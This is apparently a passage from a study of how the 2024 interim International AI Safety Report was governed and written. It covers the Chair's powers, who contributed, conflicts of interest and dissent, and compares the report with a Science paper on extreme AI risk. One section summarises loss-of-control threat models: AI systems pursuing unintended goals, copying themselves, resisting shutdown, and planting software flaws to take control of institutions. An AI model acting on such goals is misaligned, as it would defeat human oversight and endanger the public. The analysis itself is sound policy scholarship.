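"Mandated" is defensible in a loose diplomatic sense, because the statement set out the report's purpose and limits and the countries agreed to support it on those terms. But a reader who knows the IPCC will take the word to mean that governments jointly decided the scope, schedule and budget, and nothing in the November documents shows that they did. "Initiated" is harder to defend, because Sunak had announced the proposal a week earlier and the other countries welcomed it as the UK's. A safer wording is that the UK commissioned the report with the support of the countries at Bletchley Park.

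The distinction would matter most if the UK lost interest. The IPCC's other members can carry on without the United States because they control the process jointly. The countries that supported the AI report had no joint body that could take over the Secretariat or appoint another chair. They could have raised the matter at the next summit, but would have had to start again.

### The Chair, the writers and the panel

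On 1 February 2024 the UK government announced the panel, a new name for the report and the rules for producing it. In the government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio said that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules published that day gave them a much smaller role.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out these rules, the principles and procedures, in 33 short numbered paragraphs. Most of the paragraphs on organisation and procedure apply only to the first report, which was due in two versions during 2024. Paragraph 14 calls for a review before any further reports.

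Paragraphs 16 and 17 make the Chair ultimately responsible for the report and give him the final decision on its scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, "including wording in the final version". The IPCC splits these powers between its member governments and their elected Bureau, while Bengio, as Chair, held all three. No paragraph explains how to choose or remove a Chair.

Giving one person this much power is useful when a report is due in a few months, because that person can settle any disagreement. It also made the report's neutrality depend heavily on Bengio. Nine days before the UK announced his appointment, he had published a call for governments to be ready to pause AI development. His views hardly disqualified him, since a chair with no opinions on AI policy would probably have known little about AI, but they made the other safeguards in the rules more important.

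Under paragraphs 18 and 19 the Chair appoints the writers, who should come from a range of backgrounds and fields, and a group of senior advisers to guide them. The Secretariat handles recruitment and advises on whom to choose, but the Chair decides. This way of choosing writers is closer to a coalition paper's than to the IPCC's, because one person invites them and no government or outside organisation has a right to nominate any. Unlike a coalition paper, the commissioned report had published criteria for Bengio to meet, including a general principle that the process should include experts with a breadth of views.

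States take part through the panel, which is covered in paragraphs 22 to 25. Each state nominates one person, as does the United Nations. The rules set no qualifications for nominees and don't allow the Chair or the UK to refuse one. A state could send a professor, a civil servant or a company executive, and Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony. The panel, chaired by Bengio, must meet at least twice during the development of each report to comment on drafts. Its membership is reconsidered after each summit.

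Paragraph 23 describes 31 nominees from the nations at Bletchley Park, plus one from the UN. The Chair's statement lists 30 participants, counting the EU. The extra member appears to be New Zealand, which is on the interim report's panel list but not on the summit list. The statement had allowed for "other partner countries".

Under paragraphs 26 to 30, the Secretariat's staff collect the panel's comments, coordinate the edits that follow, and advise the Chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. They can't overrule him, but organising the comments and helping with the edits gives them some influence on the text, and they worked for the government that had commissioned the report.

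The rules do not require review by anyone outside the process. They also do not require the Secretariat to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies, although the IPCC publishes both for its own reports. Under paragraph 3, the process should be open and publicly known, subject to government confidentiality and security classification.

### Sources, interests and neutrality

Paragraph 9 allows sources that are not peer-reviewed, because the field moves so quickly. Writers should cite only "high-quality" sources, which the rules do not define, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence where relevant. The IPCC also lets its authors use some literature that no journal has reviewed, but under a separate procedure. They may include unpublished material only if they fully justify it and reviewers can access it.

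Some such concession was unavoidable, because if the writers had waited for journals, they would have had little to cite on any model released in the previous six months. But it allowed preprints of every kind, including the coalition papers, and companies' reports on their own products. A commissioned report could therefore rely in places on the same unreviewed work as a volunteer one, and the writers had to judge the quality of that work themselves.

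Under paragraph 7, reports should be transparent about their sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs", which is more than most of the coalition papers offered. But the rule doesn't bar anyone with a financial interest from contributing, or specify what contributors must declare or where readers can find the declarations.

Paragraph 11 sets the neutrality rule: "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations." It uses "will" where nearly all the surrounding principles use "should", so the drafters seem to have meant it as an obligation. It also goes further than the Chair's statement, which ruled out recommendations but did not mention neutrality.

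The ban on recommendations clearly excludes a sentence such as "Governments should make developers submit their models to outside testing." It allows "Outside testers found flaws that the developers had missed" if the evidence is good, because that is a finding. A sentence such as "Governments could require outside testing before release" is harder to judge. It is not a recommendation, but a report that included it and left out the costs of testing would not be neutral.

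The IPCC's equivalent rule gives clearer guidance on such cases. Its reports should also be neutral on policy, but the IPCC (2013) adds that they may need to deal objectively with factors relevant to applying particular policies. IPCC authors can therefore assess whether a carbon tax cuts emissions without worrying that the subject is forbidden. Paragraph 11 has no such clause, so the Chair, who had the final say on every sentence, had to decide how far the AI report could go in assessing regulation and, in effect, whether he was being neutral.

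### An objection to a sentence

Suppose that a draft contains this invented sentence: "Outside testers have found dangerous abilities that developers' own tests missed." The evidence is two preprints. One nominee thinks this is too thin, and also that the sentence nudges readers towards compulsory outside testing, which her government opposes. The UK government laid down what happens next:

1. She objects at a panel meeting (paragraph 24), and the Secretariat collects her comment with everyone else's (paragraph 28).
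2. The Chair and the Secretariat look for wording that the whole panel can accept (paragraph 31). They might offer "In two small studies, outside testers found...", which is more accurate and could well satisfy her.
3. If it doesn't, the Chair decides (paragraph 32). He can cut the sentence, soften it or keep it. Say he keeps it.
4. The panel receives a near-final version, and the nominee may have her differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix (paragraph 33).

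A panel member who objects to a sentence can have her objection published in the report, but she cannot have the sentence removed. Under the rules, this would be true even if all 32 members agreed with her. In practice, few governments would want to cite a report whose chair had overridden most of the panel, so members have more influence when more of them object.

This is an improvement on the coalition papers, whose authors could leave unhappy without readers finding out. But only panel members have the right. If the Chair had cut the sentence and a writer had disagreed, the writer would have had no more recourse than a coalition author. The rules also don't specify how long a differing view may be or who drafts it.

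If a government delegate objected to the same sentence in an IPCC summary for policymakers, the written rules could lead to a similar outcome. Under the IPCC's principles, governments must do their best to reach consensus, and if they fail, differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". But the sentence enters the approved summary only if the governments in the room accept it, and a delegate can keep objecting until the session has to end. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes delegations reopening passages that the meeting had already approved, or staying away from the small group that worked out a compromise and then contesting the result.

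Something similar happened in the 2014 dispute over grouping countries by income in the summary on cutting emissions. According to one author's account in Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, the final session ran from nine on Friday morning to half past seven on Saturday, with an hour and a half of breaks. After attempts at compromise failed, Saudi Arabia got its way, and every reference to the parts of the main report that mentioned income groups was removed from the summary.

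The IPCC authors' near-veto over wording is less effective against deletions. As Hughes explains, they judge whether a proposed change is consistent with the underlying report, and leaving a sentence out usually contradicts nothing. The sentence about outside testers would probably survive in the full report, which governments don't review line by line, and its authors could publish it elsewhere. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) describes a chart of emissions growth that appeared in *Science* after governments had kept it out of the 2014 summary.

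A minister reading the AI report would see the disputed sentence, and the nominee's objection if she had asked for it to be included, while one reading only the climate summary might never learn that the sentence had existed. But governments would have approved everything else in the climate summary, so they would find it awkward to dispute later. The nominee's government has approved nothing in the AI report, and could reject the sentence the day it was published without contradicting anything it had agreed to.

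## Who wrote and reviewed the interim report, February to May 2024

Bengio and his team had about six months to produce the interim report, and only fifteen weeks were left when the UK government published the rules and named the panel. The report came out on 17 May 2024 with nearly 80 pages of text and more than 860 references. The rules gave Bengio the final say, so the quality of the process depended heavily on how he used that authority.

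### The 75 contributors

A "diverse group of 75" experts contributed to the report, according to its executive summary. The UK government printed their names at the front in four groups, which add up to 75, not counting Bengio.

| Group | People | Who chose them | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN, one each | Commented on the scope and the drafts |
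| Writing group | 16 | the Chair | Drafted the text |
| Senior advisers | 26 | the Chair | Guided the writers |
| Scientific coordinator | 1 | the Chair | Worked alongside the writers |

The scientific coordinator was Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The rules don't mention this post, but they let the Chair appoint the people who contribute to the drafting, which presumably includes the coordinator.

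Governments and international bodies therefore chose 32 of the 75, and Bengio chose the other 43, including everyone listed as a writer. Official descriptions tend to lead with the 30 countries, which makes this easy to miss. The UK government writes on its web page for the report that the panel oversaw the work, but according to the report's disclaimer, the Chair oversaw it, as the rules provide.

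The panel's members were not all scientists. The printed list gives their employers, and the UK government gives their job titles in an online list, which it has since updated with a member from the OECD and a different Kenyan nominee. Sorted by main job, the original 32 were:

- 16 serving officials, from ministries, public agencies, the European Commission and the UN
- 6 academics, five at universities and one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
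- 3 people at other research organisations, in Australia, Germany and Spain
- 3 people from companies, nominated by Japan, Mexico and the Philippines
- 4 people at bodies that are hard to place, such as the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy

The boundaries between these groups are debatable. Australia's research organisation, for example, is a government agency, and counting members from it and the Dutch council as officials would bring the number of officials to 18. On any reasonable count, officials made up at least half the panel and university academics less than a quarter.

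Three of the 16 officials were chief science advisers, those of Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand's business ministry. But Turkey sent its industry ministry's director general for EU and foreign relations, and the United Arab Emirates sent a senior research analyst from its cabinet ministry. The rules set no qualifications, so each state decided whether to send a scientist or a representative to the panel.

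The 30 countries came from all of the UN's regional groups. In an early assessment, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found the process "not wholly inclusive", because only a few dozen countries took part and most of them were rich.

Half of the 16 writers worked at universities. The others came from research institutes and non-profit groups, including Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing power and data, and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China. None listed a commercial AI developer as an affiliation. Of the 26 senior advisers, 19 worked at universities. More than half of the advisers worked in the United States or Britain, and the others included people based in Nigeria, Brazil, Chile, South Korea and China.

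The disclaimer says the report does not represent the views of the Chair, Bengio, or of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups", although Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it. This is broader than the authorship note on the 2020 coalition paper, which exempted the five corresponding authors. Such a disclaimer is reasonable for a synthesis, because its writers have to describe positions they reject. But it also means that an official can't cite the report as the opinion of 75 experts, just as they can't cite the 2020 paper as the opinion of its 59 authors.

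### Steps in the review

Bengio's foreword and his note at the end of the report, read together with the rules, give a fairly clear picture of the review:

1. The panel commented on the scope of the report. Bengio credits these first comments with shaping it.
2. The writers drafted the text with direction and advice from the senior advisers. Yejin Choi, one of the writers, described the report as "vetted by a diverse group of senior advisors" in the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the press release for the launch.
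3. The team asked selected outsiders for help with particular sections. The acknowledgements name five British organisations (the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute) and three individual researchers.
4. The panel commented on the full draft. Under the rules, the Secretariat collected these comments and coordinated the edits.
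5. Panel members received a near-final version, and anyone who still disagreed could have a differing view printed.

Bengio picked the senior advisers for the interim report and decided what to do about their comments. Everyone involved knew who the advisers were, and under the rules they shared the credit for the report. Nobody could reject it, and it had to be ready for the Seoul summit, held the week after publication. In anonymous peer review, by contrast, an independent editor picks the reviewers, keeps their names from the authors and can reject the paper. An anonymous referee loses nothing by calling a chapter hopeless, while a senior adviser whose name will appear at the front has good reason to improve a weak chapter but much less reason to try to stop publication.

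The process was still far more demanding than posting an unreviewed preprint. Thirty-two people whom Bengio had not chosen could read the whole draft and have their objections printed, a right that none of the coalition papers gave outsiders. Far more people saw the draft than the two or three who usually referee a journal article.

They could probably tell when a chapter was lopsided or ignored poorer countries, but an official from an industry ministry was unlikely to look up a reference and check whether the experiment supported the sentence citing it. That work fell to the writers, advisers and outside specialists, all of whom the Chair's team had selected.

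The UK government published neither the drafts nor the comments, so it is hard to tell how much the comments changed the report. Bengio wrote that the panel had "broadened and strengthened" it. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, said in the UK government's press release that his "major suggestions" had gone into the text at different levels from the beginning to the final version. His statement is weak evidence because the press release was full of compliments, but it is fairly specific, and his government had no obvious reason to flatter the British one.

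The writers also had to decide which sources were good enough. The rules called for "high-quality" sources without defining the term, but the report's introduction lists criteria. A good source makes an original contribution, engages with existing research, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods and their limits, and has influenced other scientists. These criteria are sensible for research papers, although a month-old preprint has had little time to influence anyone. Some references, such as Meta's web page announcing its Llama 3 model, would not meet most of the criteria. Citing that page for an example of a chatbot-style or open-source model is harmless, but the writers seem to have treated the criteria as guidance rather than strict requirements.

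### Keeping companies out

Bengio writes in his closing note that the team "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". The coalition papers of mid-2023, by contrast, had many authors who worked at AI developers.

Industry was never fully excluded, because states could nominate anyone they liked to the panel. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and the UK government named him first when it introduced the panel's "prominent international figures" in February. The nominees of Mexico and the Philippines had founded or co-founded smaller firms. All three could comment on the scope and the full draft. Bengio's note lists the writers, the senior advisers and the experts consulted on particular sections as sources of input, but not the panel. He probably meant only that he had not invited anyone from industry.

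Sony did not develop any of the chatbots the report discusses, so Kitano had far less at stake in a paragraph on dangerous capabilities than an OpenAI executive would have had. But Sony also owns a large music and film business, which gave its nominee an interest in the report's section on possible copyright infringement by AI developers. Readers can't find out whether he commented on that section.

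Two of the senior advisers changed jobs. According to notes beside their names, Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology contributed before taking up a role at Meta, and Paul Christiano before taking up one at the US AI Safety Institute. Nothing suggests that either of them acted improperly, but the notes don't give the dates they accepted the new jobs, and people usually accept a job some time before they start it. Only Fung's move bears on the exclusion of companies, since Christiano went to a government body.

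Government bodies had interests too. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, describes its core work as measuring the risks of advanced models. The institute supplied the interim report's Secretariat and, according to the acknowledgements, commented on the report. Bengio, the Chair, sat on the institute's External Advisory Board, so he advised the organisation whose staff were working for him. An institute that tests models gains if governments come to believe in testing, and the interim report has a whole chapter on methods of assessing models.

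The writers still concluded that every existing method has limitations and can't provide strong assurances against most of the harms in question, so the chapter doesn't read like an advertisement for the institute. Pouget and colleagues called the institute's knowledgeable Secretariat a "significant boon". The arrangement may well have improved the report, but the contributor list mentions only Bengio's university and Mila.

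### Company evidence and the asterisks

Bengio's team did not ask the leading AI developers to comment on the draft, but relied on a great deal of what those companies had published. The interim report's reference list puts an asterisk next to a source if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint and at least half of its authors worked for an AI company. Of the first 50 references, most of which concern current models and their capabilities, 21 have an asterisk, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's document on the Claude 3 models.

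Few journals offer readers anything similar. But a good deal of company work has no asterisk, because papers published in a journal or at a peer-reviewed conference don't get one, whoever wrote them. Google researchers wrote most of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and OpenAI researchers wrote most of the paper on GPT-3. Both are in the first 50 references without an asterisk, as is the paper in *Nature* on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Referees had checked these papers, which is a reason for the rule, but their checks didn't remove the authors' financial interest. A reader who counts asterisks to find out how much of the evidence came from companies will therefore get too low a number.

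Excluding company reviewers also had the drawback of making some figures harder to check. In a chart of the computing power used to train well-known models, the writers warn that the figures for recent undisclosed models such as GPT-4 could be wrong by a factor of five. OpenAI knew the true figure for GPT-4 but had chosen not to publish it. The company might have refused to help, but a reviewer from OpenAI could at least have warned the writers if their estimate was far off.

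A company that comments on a draft can correct mistakes, but it can also lobby for softer wording. It was reasonable to forgo the corrections to avoid the lobbying in a first report that was written in a hurry and whose chair had complete control of the text. Bengio did not treat the exclusion as permanent, and in the same note he invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition.

### Declarations of interest

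The UK government had promised in its rules to be transparent about contributors' interests. But neither the interim report nor the government's web pages for the report and the panel contain any declarations of interest. To judge contributors' interests, readers have only the affiliations, the two notes about new jobs and the asterisks.

The interim report's contributor list gives only the University of California, Berkeley, as the affiliation of Dawn Song, one of the senior advisers. The acknowledgements in the *Science* version of the October 2023 coalition paper, published the same month, also list Song as president of Oasis Labs. The omission is probably harmless, since a company role need not affect anyone's advice on a synthesis, but the coalition paper was more transparent on this point than the government's report.

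Declarations of interests would have been easy to publish. Seventy-six people could have filled in a one-page form, and the Secretariat could have put the answers in an appendix. The declarations would also have covered the members whom the Chair had no power to refuse. The problem continued after the interim report, and Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* later made a similar complaint about how the UN Panel disclosed and managed its members' interests.

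### The two differing views

The report prints two differing views, and both are from the same person, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the country's science funding agency.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". The report says that the future of AI is not predetermined, but Seoighe thought its language could leave the impression that the outlook for humanity is bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

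In the second view, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the circulation of information, and to cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks to society. Seoighe also asked for material on human rights assessments carried out before developers build and deploy a system, and called the absence of this material a "significant omission".

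Neither view disputes a finding. The first is partly a complaint about scope, because the writers had set out to cover risks and said they would not try to assess all of AI's benefits. A report limited to what could go wrong will sound gloomy even if every sentence is fair. Pouget and colleagues mention Seoighe's dissent and make the related point that many countries and companies care at least as much about AI's benefits as about its risks. The second view conflicts with the neutrality rule. The writers said they would not discuss policy interventions, and a survey of regulatory approaches is hard to write without doing so. Human rights assessments would have been easier to include, since authors can describe what an assessment involves and how well it works without recommending it.

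The other 31 members did not necessarily agree with everything. They may have been satisfied with the edits, or they may not have thought a footnote worth the trouble. An official may also need a minister's permission to disagree in print with a report that the minister supports. The writers say that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and most of those disagreements are not attributed to anyone. At least one other member, Australia's nominee Bronwyn Fox, wanted something different from future editions. She praised the report in the launch press release and added that she looked forward to her country "elevating the voices and experience of First Nations peoples" in later ones.

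The views are also very short and in reported speech, with openings such as "Noted concern that". Someone seems to have summarised Seoighe's position, and readers don't get the argument behind it. They still learn who objected and to what, whereas participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop who thought the resulting coalition paper was about the wrong danger got one anonymous sentence in an appendix.

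### What Bengio conceded

Bengio's closing note is unusually candid for a government publication. The short time available, he writes, forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope, and many important issues went unaddressed or got only brief treatment. He wanted the next edition to:

- draw on a larger body of research
- be more explicit, in some cases, about how convincing a study is, given its methods
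- give more nuanced and concise assessments of the state of the science
- take evidence from companies and from more civil society groups
- say more about the environment and about the "AI Divide", which keeps people in much of the world from sharing equally in the benefits
- define more exactly which kinds of AI it covers

The second and third items are the most serious. A minister relies on a synthesis to show whether a finding comes from one small experiment or from twenty good ones. Bengio was satisfied with what the team had done in the time available, but he said readers could not always tell how much weight a study deserved.

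He also concedes that the team consulted only "a very limited set" of civil society organisations. All five organisations in the acknowledgements are British, and one is the government's own AI Safety Institute. A short deadline explains why the team asked groups it already knew, though contacting groups abroad would have taken no longer.

The note covers the report's contents and contributors, but Bengio doesn't discuss his own powers as Chair. Pouget and colleagues list among the limitations that the UK set the procedures "unilaterally" and gave the Chair full editorial control. They also point out that the process could not use classified or proprietary data, or hear from the public. Their own proposal for a permanent yearly report would keep editorial control with independent academics, but would give it to an international group with a lasting mandate and a permanent home.

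### The same people twice

A sceptic could call the interim report another coalition paper, paid for by the UK government. Bengio had signed three of the five coalition papers published between 2018 and 2023, and eight of the report's 75 contributors had signed at least one.

| Person | Role in the interim report | Coalition papers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | April 2020, May 2023, October 2023 |
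| Sören Mindermann | Scientific coordinator | October 2023 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Writing group | April 2020 |
| Saif Khan | Panel (United States) | April 2020 |
| Paul Christiano | Senior adviser | May 2023 |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | October 2023 |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | October 2023 |
| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser | October 2023 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | October 2023 |

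The October 2023 paper called on governments to be ready to pause AI development, and six of its 24 authors had a part in the interim report, which was supposed to be neutral on policy. Bengio had the final say on everything in the report, and Mindermann coordinated the science. Mindermann was also one of the two people who had probably done most of the drafting of the October paper.

Some connections also don't show up in a count of signatures. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both commented on the interim report, and each had supplied one of the six conveners of the July 2023 paper. A third convener, Jade Leung, joined the AI Safety Institute in October 2023 and was its chief technology officer by the time the interim report appeared, according to the AI Security Institute.

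Sociologists have described this kind of network in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues that traces how the AI safety community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study found that the community's close-knit networks rely heavily on trust and reputation, that a relatively small group has outsized influence on policy, and that there is a risk of everyone thinking alike. Neither work is about the interim report, but a chair who has to recruit 43 people in a few months will naturally turn to people he trusts.

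The paper by Pouget and colleagues, which assessed the report, had 24 co-authors, including Kwan Yee Ng, who had been in the report's writing group, and three others who had signed coalition papers. The overlap continued in 2025, when Bengio, Mindermann, Russell, Song, Zhang and Stephen Casper, another of the report's writers, helped to plan or write *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety.

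The best evidence against the objection is that 67 of the 75 contributors, or 89%, had signed none of the five papers. Khan was the only one of the 32 panel members who had signed any, and Besiroglu the only one of the 16 writers. Bengio wrote that the 26 senior advisers had "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds", and the list supports this. It includes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led work on AI and civil rights in the White House. The writers included Deborah Raji, who researches bias in facial recognition, a harm that AI systems are already causing. Someone who wanted to reproduce the October paper would probably not have invited these three.

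The interim report's writing group was mostly different from the earlier one, and the nominees and advisers greatly increased the number of people who read and criticised the text. Control over the text widened much less, because Bengio had invited the advisers and neither they nor the panel could overrule him. To judge how much this mattered, a reader would need the drafts and the panel's comments, to see what happened when someone from outside the network objected to a passage.

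## What each kind of document said in May 2024

Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang helped to produce two documents on AI risk that came out in May 2024. The UK government published the interim report on 17 May. On 20 May, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the revised version of their October 2023 coalition paper. Comparing the two shows how the same people write with and without a neutrality rule.

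Many of the differences probably come from the kind of document each group was writing, since the evidence was largely the same. But the comparison is imperfect, because 70 other people contributed to the interim report, 19 others signed the *Science* paper, and the report is many times longer.

### How fast AI would improve

Both groups thought that AI had improved quickly, mainly because companies were using far more computing power. They wrote, in nearly identical words, that technology companies had the cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than their latest ones, and both cited Alphabet's annual report for 2022.

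The interim report cautioned that anything beyond that size might be hard to finance, and that shortages of data, electricity or chips could slow growth sooner. According to the report, some researchers expected more computing power, perhaps with a few new ideas, to produce systems as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Others thought deep learning, the method behind current systems, lacked essentials such as causal reasoning and common sense, which greater scale alone would not supply. The executive summary said that "experts disagree on what to expect even in the near future".

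The October 2023 preprint, which the writers cite at least four times, is one source for the faster view. They refer to people who hold the preprint's views as "some AI researchers", "a subset of researchers" and "some leading researchers". Bengio, who had the final say on the wording, was one of these researchers.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, presents the faster view without the opposing one. It grants that current systems lack important capabilities and that nobody knows how long these will take to develop. But it sees "no fundamental reason" for progress to stop at human level, and it asks readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next". It also argues that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". Much of the paper's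 policy advice depends on this claim, and readers who accept it don't need to settle the disagreement about speed. The interim report has no equivalent sentence because it left that judgment to governments.

The short format also made the *Science* paper less precise. It states that AI training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year, without mentioning in the text that the study it cites is about computer vision. The interim report gives a range of 1.5 to 3 times a year and separate figures for different fields. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in image classification, while in language modelling the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year.

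"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," published in *Science*, says that unforeseen capabilities "appear spontaneously" as developers build larger systems. The interim report describes this as disputed, because some seemingly sudden jumps in capability look gradual when researchers measure progress differently.

### Losing control of AI systems

The interim report defines loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. According to the report, experts broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 were not capable enough to pose this risk, but they disagreed about future systems. Some found the scenarios implausible, some found them likely, and others considered them unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

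In the *Science* paper, by contrast, Bengio and his co-authors warn that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems" and that this could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

Their argument has three main steps, and the interim report's writers discuss a version of each, usually with a caveat:

1. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, so a system may learn to pursue something else. The interim report's writers agree that this happens, and give the example of chatbots that flatter users to win approval. They add that better training tools have made some of the more capable recent systems easier to control.
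2. A system with the wrong goal might gather money and allies, copy itself to other computers, and resist attempts to stop it. The interim report's writers describe mathematical findings that many idealised agents would behave in this way. But most of that work assumes a goal chosen at random, and developers have a good deal of influence over the goals of real systems.
3. People might hand over control voluntarily, because AI is cheaper and faster than they are. Here the two documents largely agree.

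Both documents also compare AI with computer worms and viruses, which have long spread and which no one has been able to eradicate. The *Science* paper cites worms as evidence that controlling software is "an old and unsolved problem". The interim report points out that viruses have not caused the internet to collapse. Both statements are true, but someone who read only one could easily misjudge how much to worry.

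The two documents also treat expert opinion differently. In 2023, several hundred AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The *Science* paper cites it in its abstract as evidence that researchers have warned of extreme risks. The interim report notes that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, and says that scientists' opinions "cannot replace this research". That standard is awkward for a coalition paper, whose authority depends heavily on who signed it.

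The even-handed wording has a serious weakness, however, because a minister learns that there are three camps but not how big they are. Each might contain a third of the experts, or one might contain nine-tenths of them. A survey like the one in the May 2023 coalition paper would have helped, even with an imperfect sample. The interim report does describe predictions of a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as "relatively fringe" among economists, but it gives no similar indication of how common each view on loss of control is.

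### Biological weapons and hacking

The interim report found "no strong evidence" that current general-purpose AI posed a biological weapons risk. A few studies had measured "uplift", or how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the internet alone, and their results were mixed. None had tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory work, which has historically been a large part of the difficulty of making such weapons. The report described future threats as hard to rule out. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because there was too little research.

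The *Science* paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" mentions biology only briefly. It lists making pandemic pathogens widely accessible among the dangerous capabilities that auditors should look for, and it describes a possible open conflict in which AI systems use biological weapons against people. It doesn't discuss how much help existing models gave anyone.

According to the interim report, AI models could complete basic hacking exercises and break into a highly insecure website, but apparently could not carry out attacks that required planning over many steps. The report found "no substantial evidence yet" that they could automate sophisticated hacking. Its writers also expected AI to help defenders, though attackers could still get in before organisations had installed the fixes. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the paper in *Science*, says that AI is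 making progress in hacking. It then describes future systems that plant flaws in the software they help to write and use those flaws to take control of banks, militaries and governments.

The interim report and the coalition papers rarely contradict each other on these subjects because the report mostly describes 2024 and the papers mostly describe what might come later. An official would have learned much more from the interim report about whether AI was already helping terrorists, but the phrase "hard to rule out" was not much help in deciding whether to start preparing.

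### What governments should do

The *Science* paper repeats the October paper's call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but it doesn't show where that share comes from. The closest it comes to a baseline is an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. If safety's share of spending were similar, raising it to a third would be an 11- to 33-fold increase. The interim report proposes no amount for safety spending.

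On legal duties, the interim report often describes a problem without saying what the law should do about it, and the *Science* paper recommends a legal response.

| Subject | Interim report | *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Companies often give auditors too little access | Regulators should require on-site access from the start of development |
| Liability | It is hard to trace harm back to whoever is responsible | Developers and owners should be legally accountable for harms they could foresee and prevent |
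| Tracking | It is very difficult to track how companies train models and how people use them | Governments should require registration and incident reports, and monitor supercomputer use |
| Companies' own safety thresholds | More work is needed to tell whether they keep risk acceptable | Companies should publish detailed commitments now, until regulation is complete |

The two kinds of document match most closely on safety cases, in which a developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that its product's risks stay within acceptable limits. Both mention aviation, medical devices and defence software as fields that use them. Both also say that a safety case is easier to make for a less capable system, so the method can work whether AI advances slowly or quickly.

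"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, concludes that developers of the most advanced AI "should carry the burden of proof". The interim report does not call for this, and it mentions two drawbacks of safety cases: they often leave out important risks, and a regulator or another third party needs the expertise to judge them. The *Science* paper partly acknowledges the second drawback. It describes it as doubtful that governments can quickly build up enough expertise to evaluate AI systems themselves, and gives this as a reason to put the burden on developers. But its approach also relies on governments employing experts and auditors to assess the developers' arguments, so the shortage of expertise would still matter.

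A minister who read only the interim report would not have learned that its Chair thought governments must be prepared to "halt" the development of exceptionally capable systems with worrying abilities. The *Science* paper said little about the experts who thought that progress was likely to slow down. It wasn't dishonest of the Chair to describe the dispute fairly in the report and take a side in the paper.

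### Whether the interim report stayed neutral

The interim report mostly followed the ban on policy recommendations. Its introduction says that policymakers must judge "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" when the evidence is ambiguous.

In the conclusion, they appear to make that judgement themselves. They write that AI's effects will probably be profound and progress may continue to be rapid, so the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need" to seek agreement and to invest in "understanding and addressing" the risks.

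The precautionary principle in policymaking is the idea that scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to delay action against a serious danger. Critics argue that precautions can also do harm, as when a regulator delays a useful medicine.

Most readers will take the sentence as advice, although "implies" could be read literally. A philosophy textbook can explain what utilitarianism implies about lying without telling anyone to be a utilitarian, but a good one would also mention that other theories exist. The interim report doesn't say that the principle is controversial, or what a government would conclude if it only weighed expected costs against expected benefits.

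The November 2023 agreement called for priorities for further research. That arguably covers putting resources into "understanding" the risks, but it doesn't cover "addressing" them. The sentence therefore seems to break the neutrality rule, though only mildly, since it names no law or amount of money. No panel member had an objection to it printed, and Ciarán Seoighe, who complained about the report's tone, did not mention the sentence.

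There are a few other lapses:

- "Governance processes need to take into account post-training algorithms", which are cheap methods of improving a model that a company has already trained.
- Human oversight is "essential" when AI is involved in high-stakes decisions.
- Policymakers face the challenge of keeping the pace of AI development "manageable from a public safety perspective".

All of this is sensible enough, and a handful of sentences in nearly 80 pages is a good record for people with such strong opinions. Having a simple rule probably helped.

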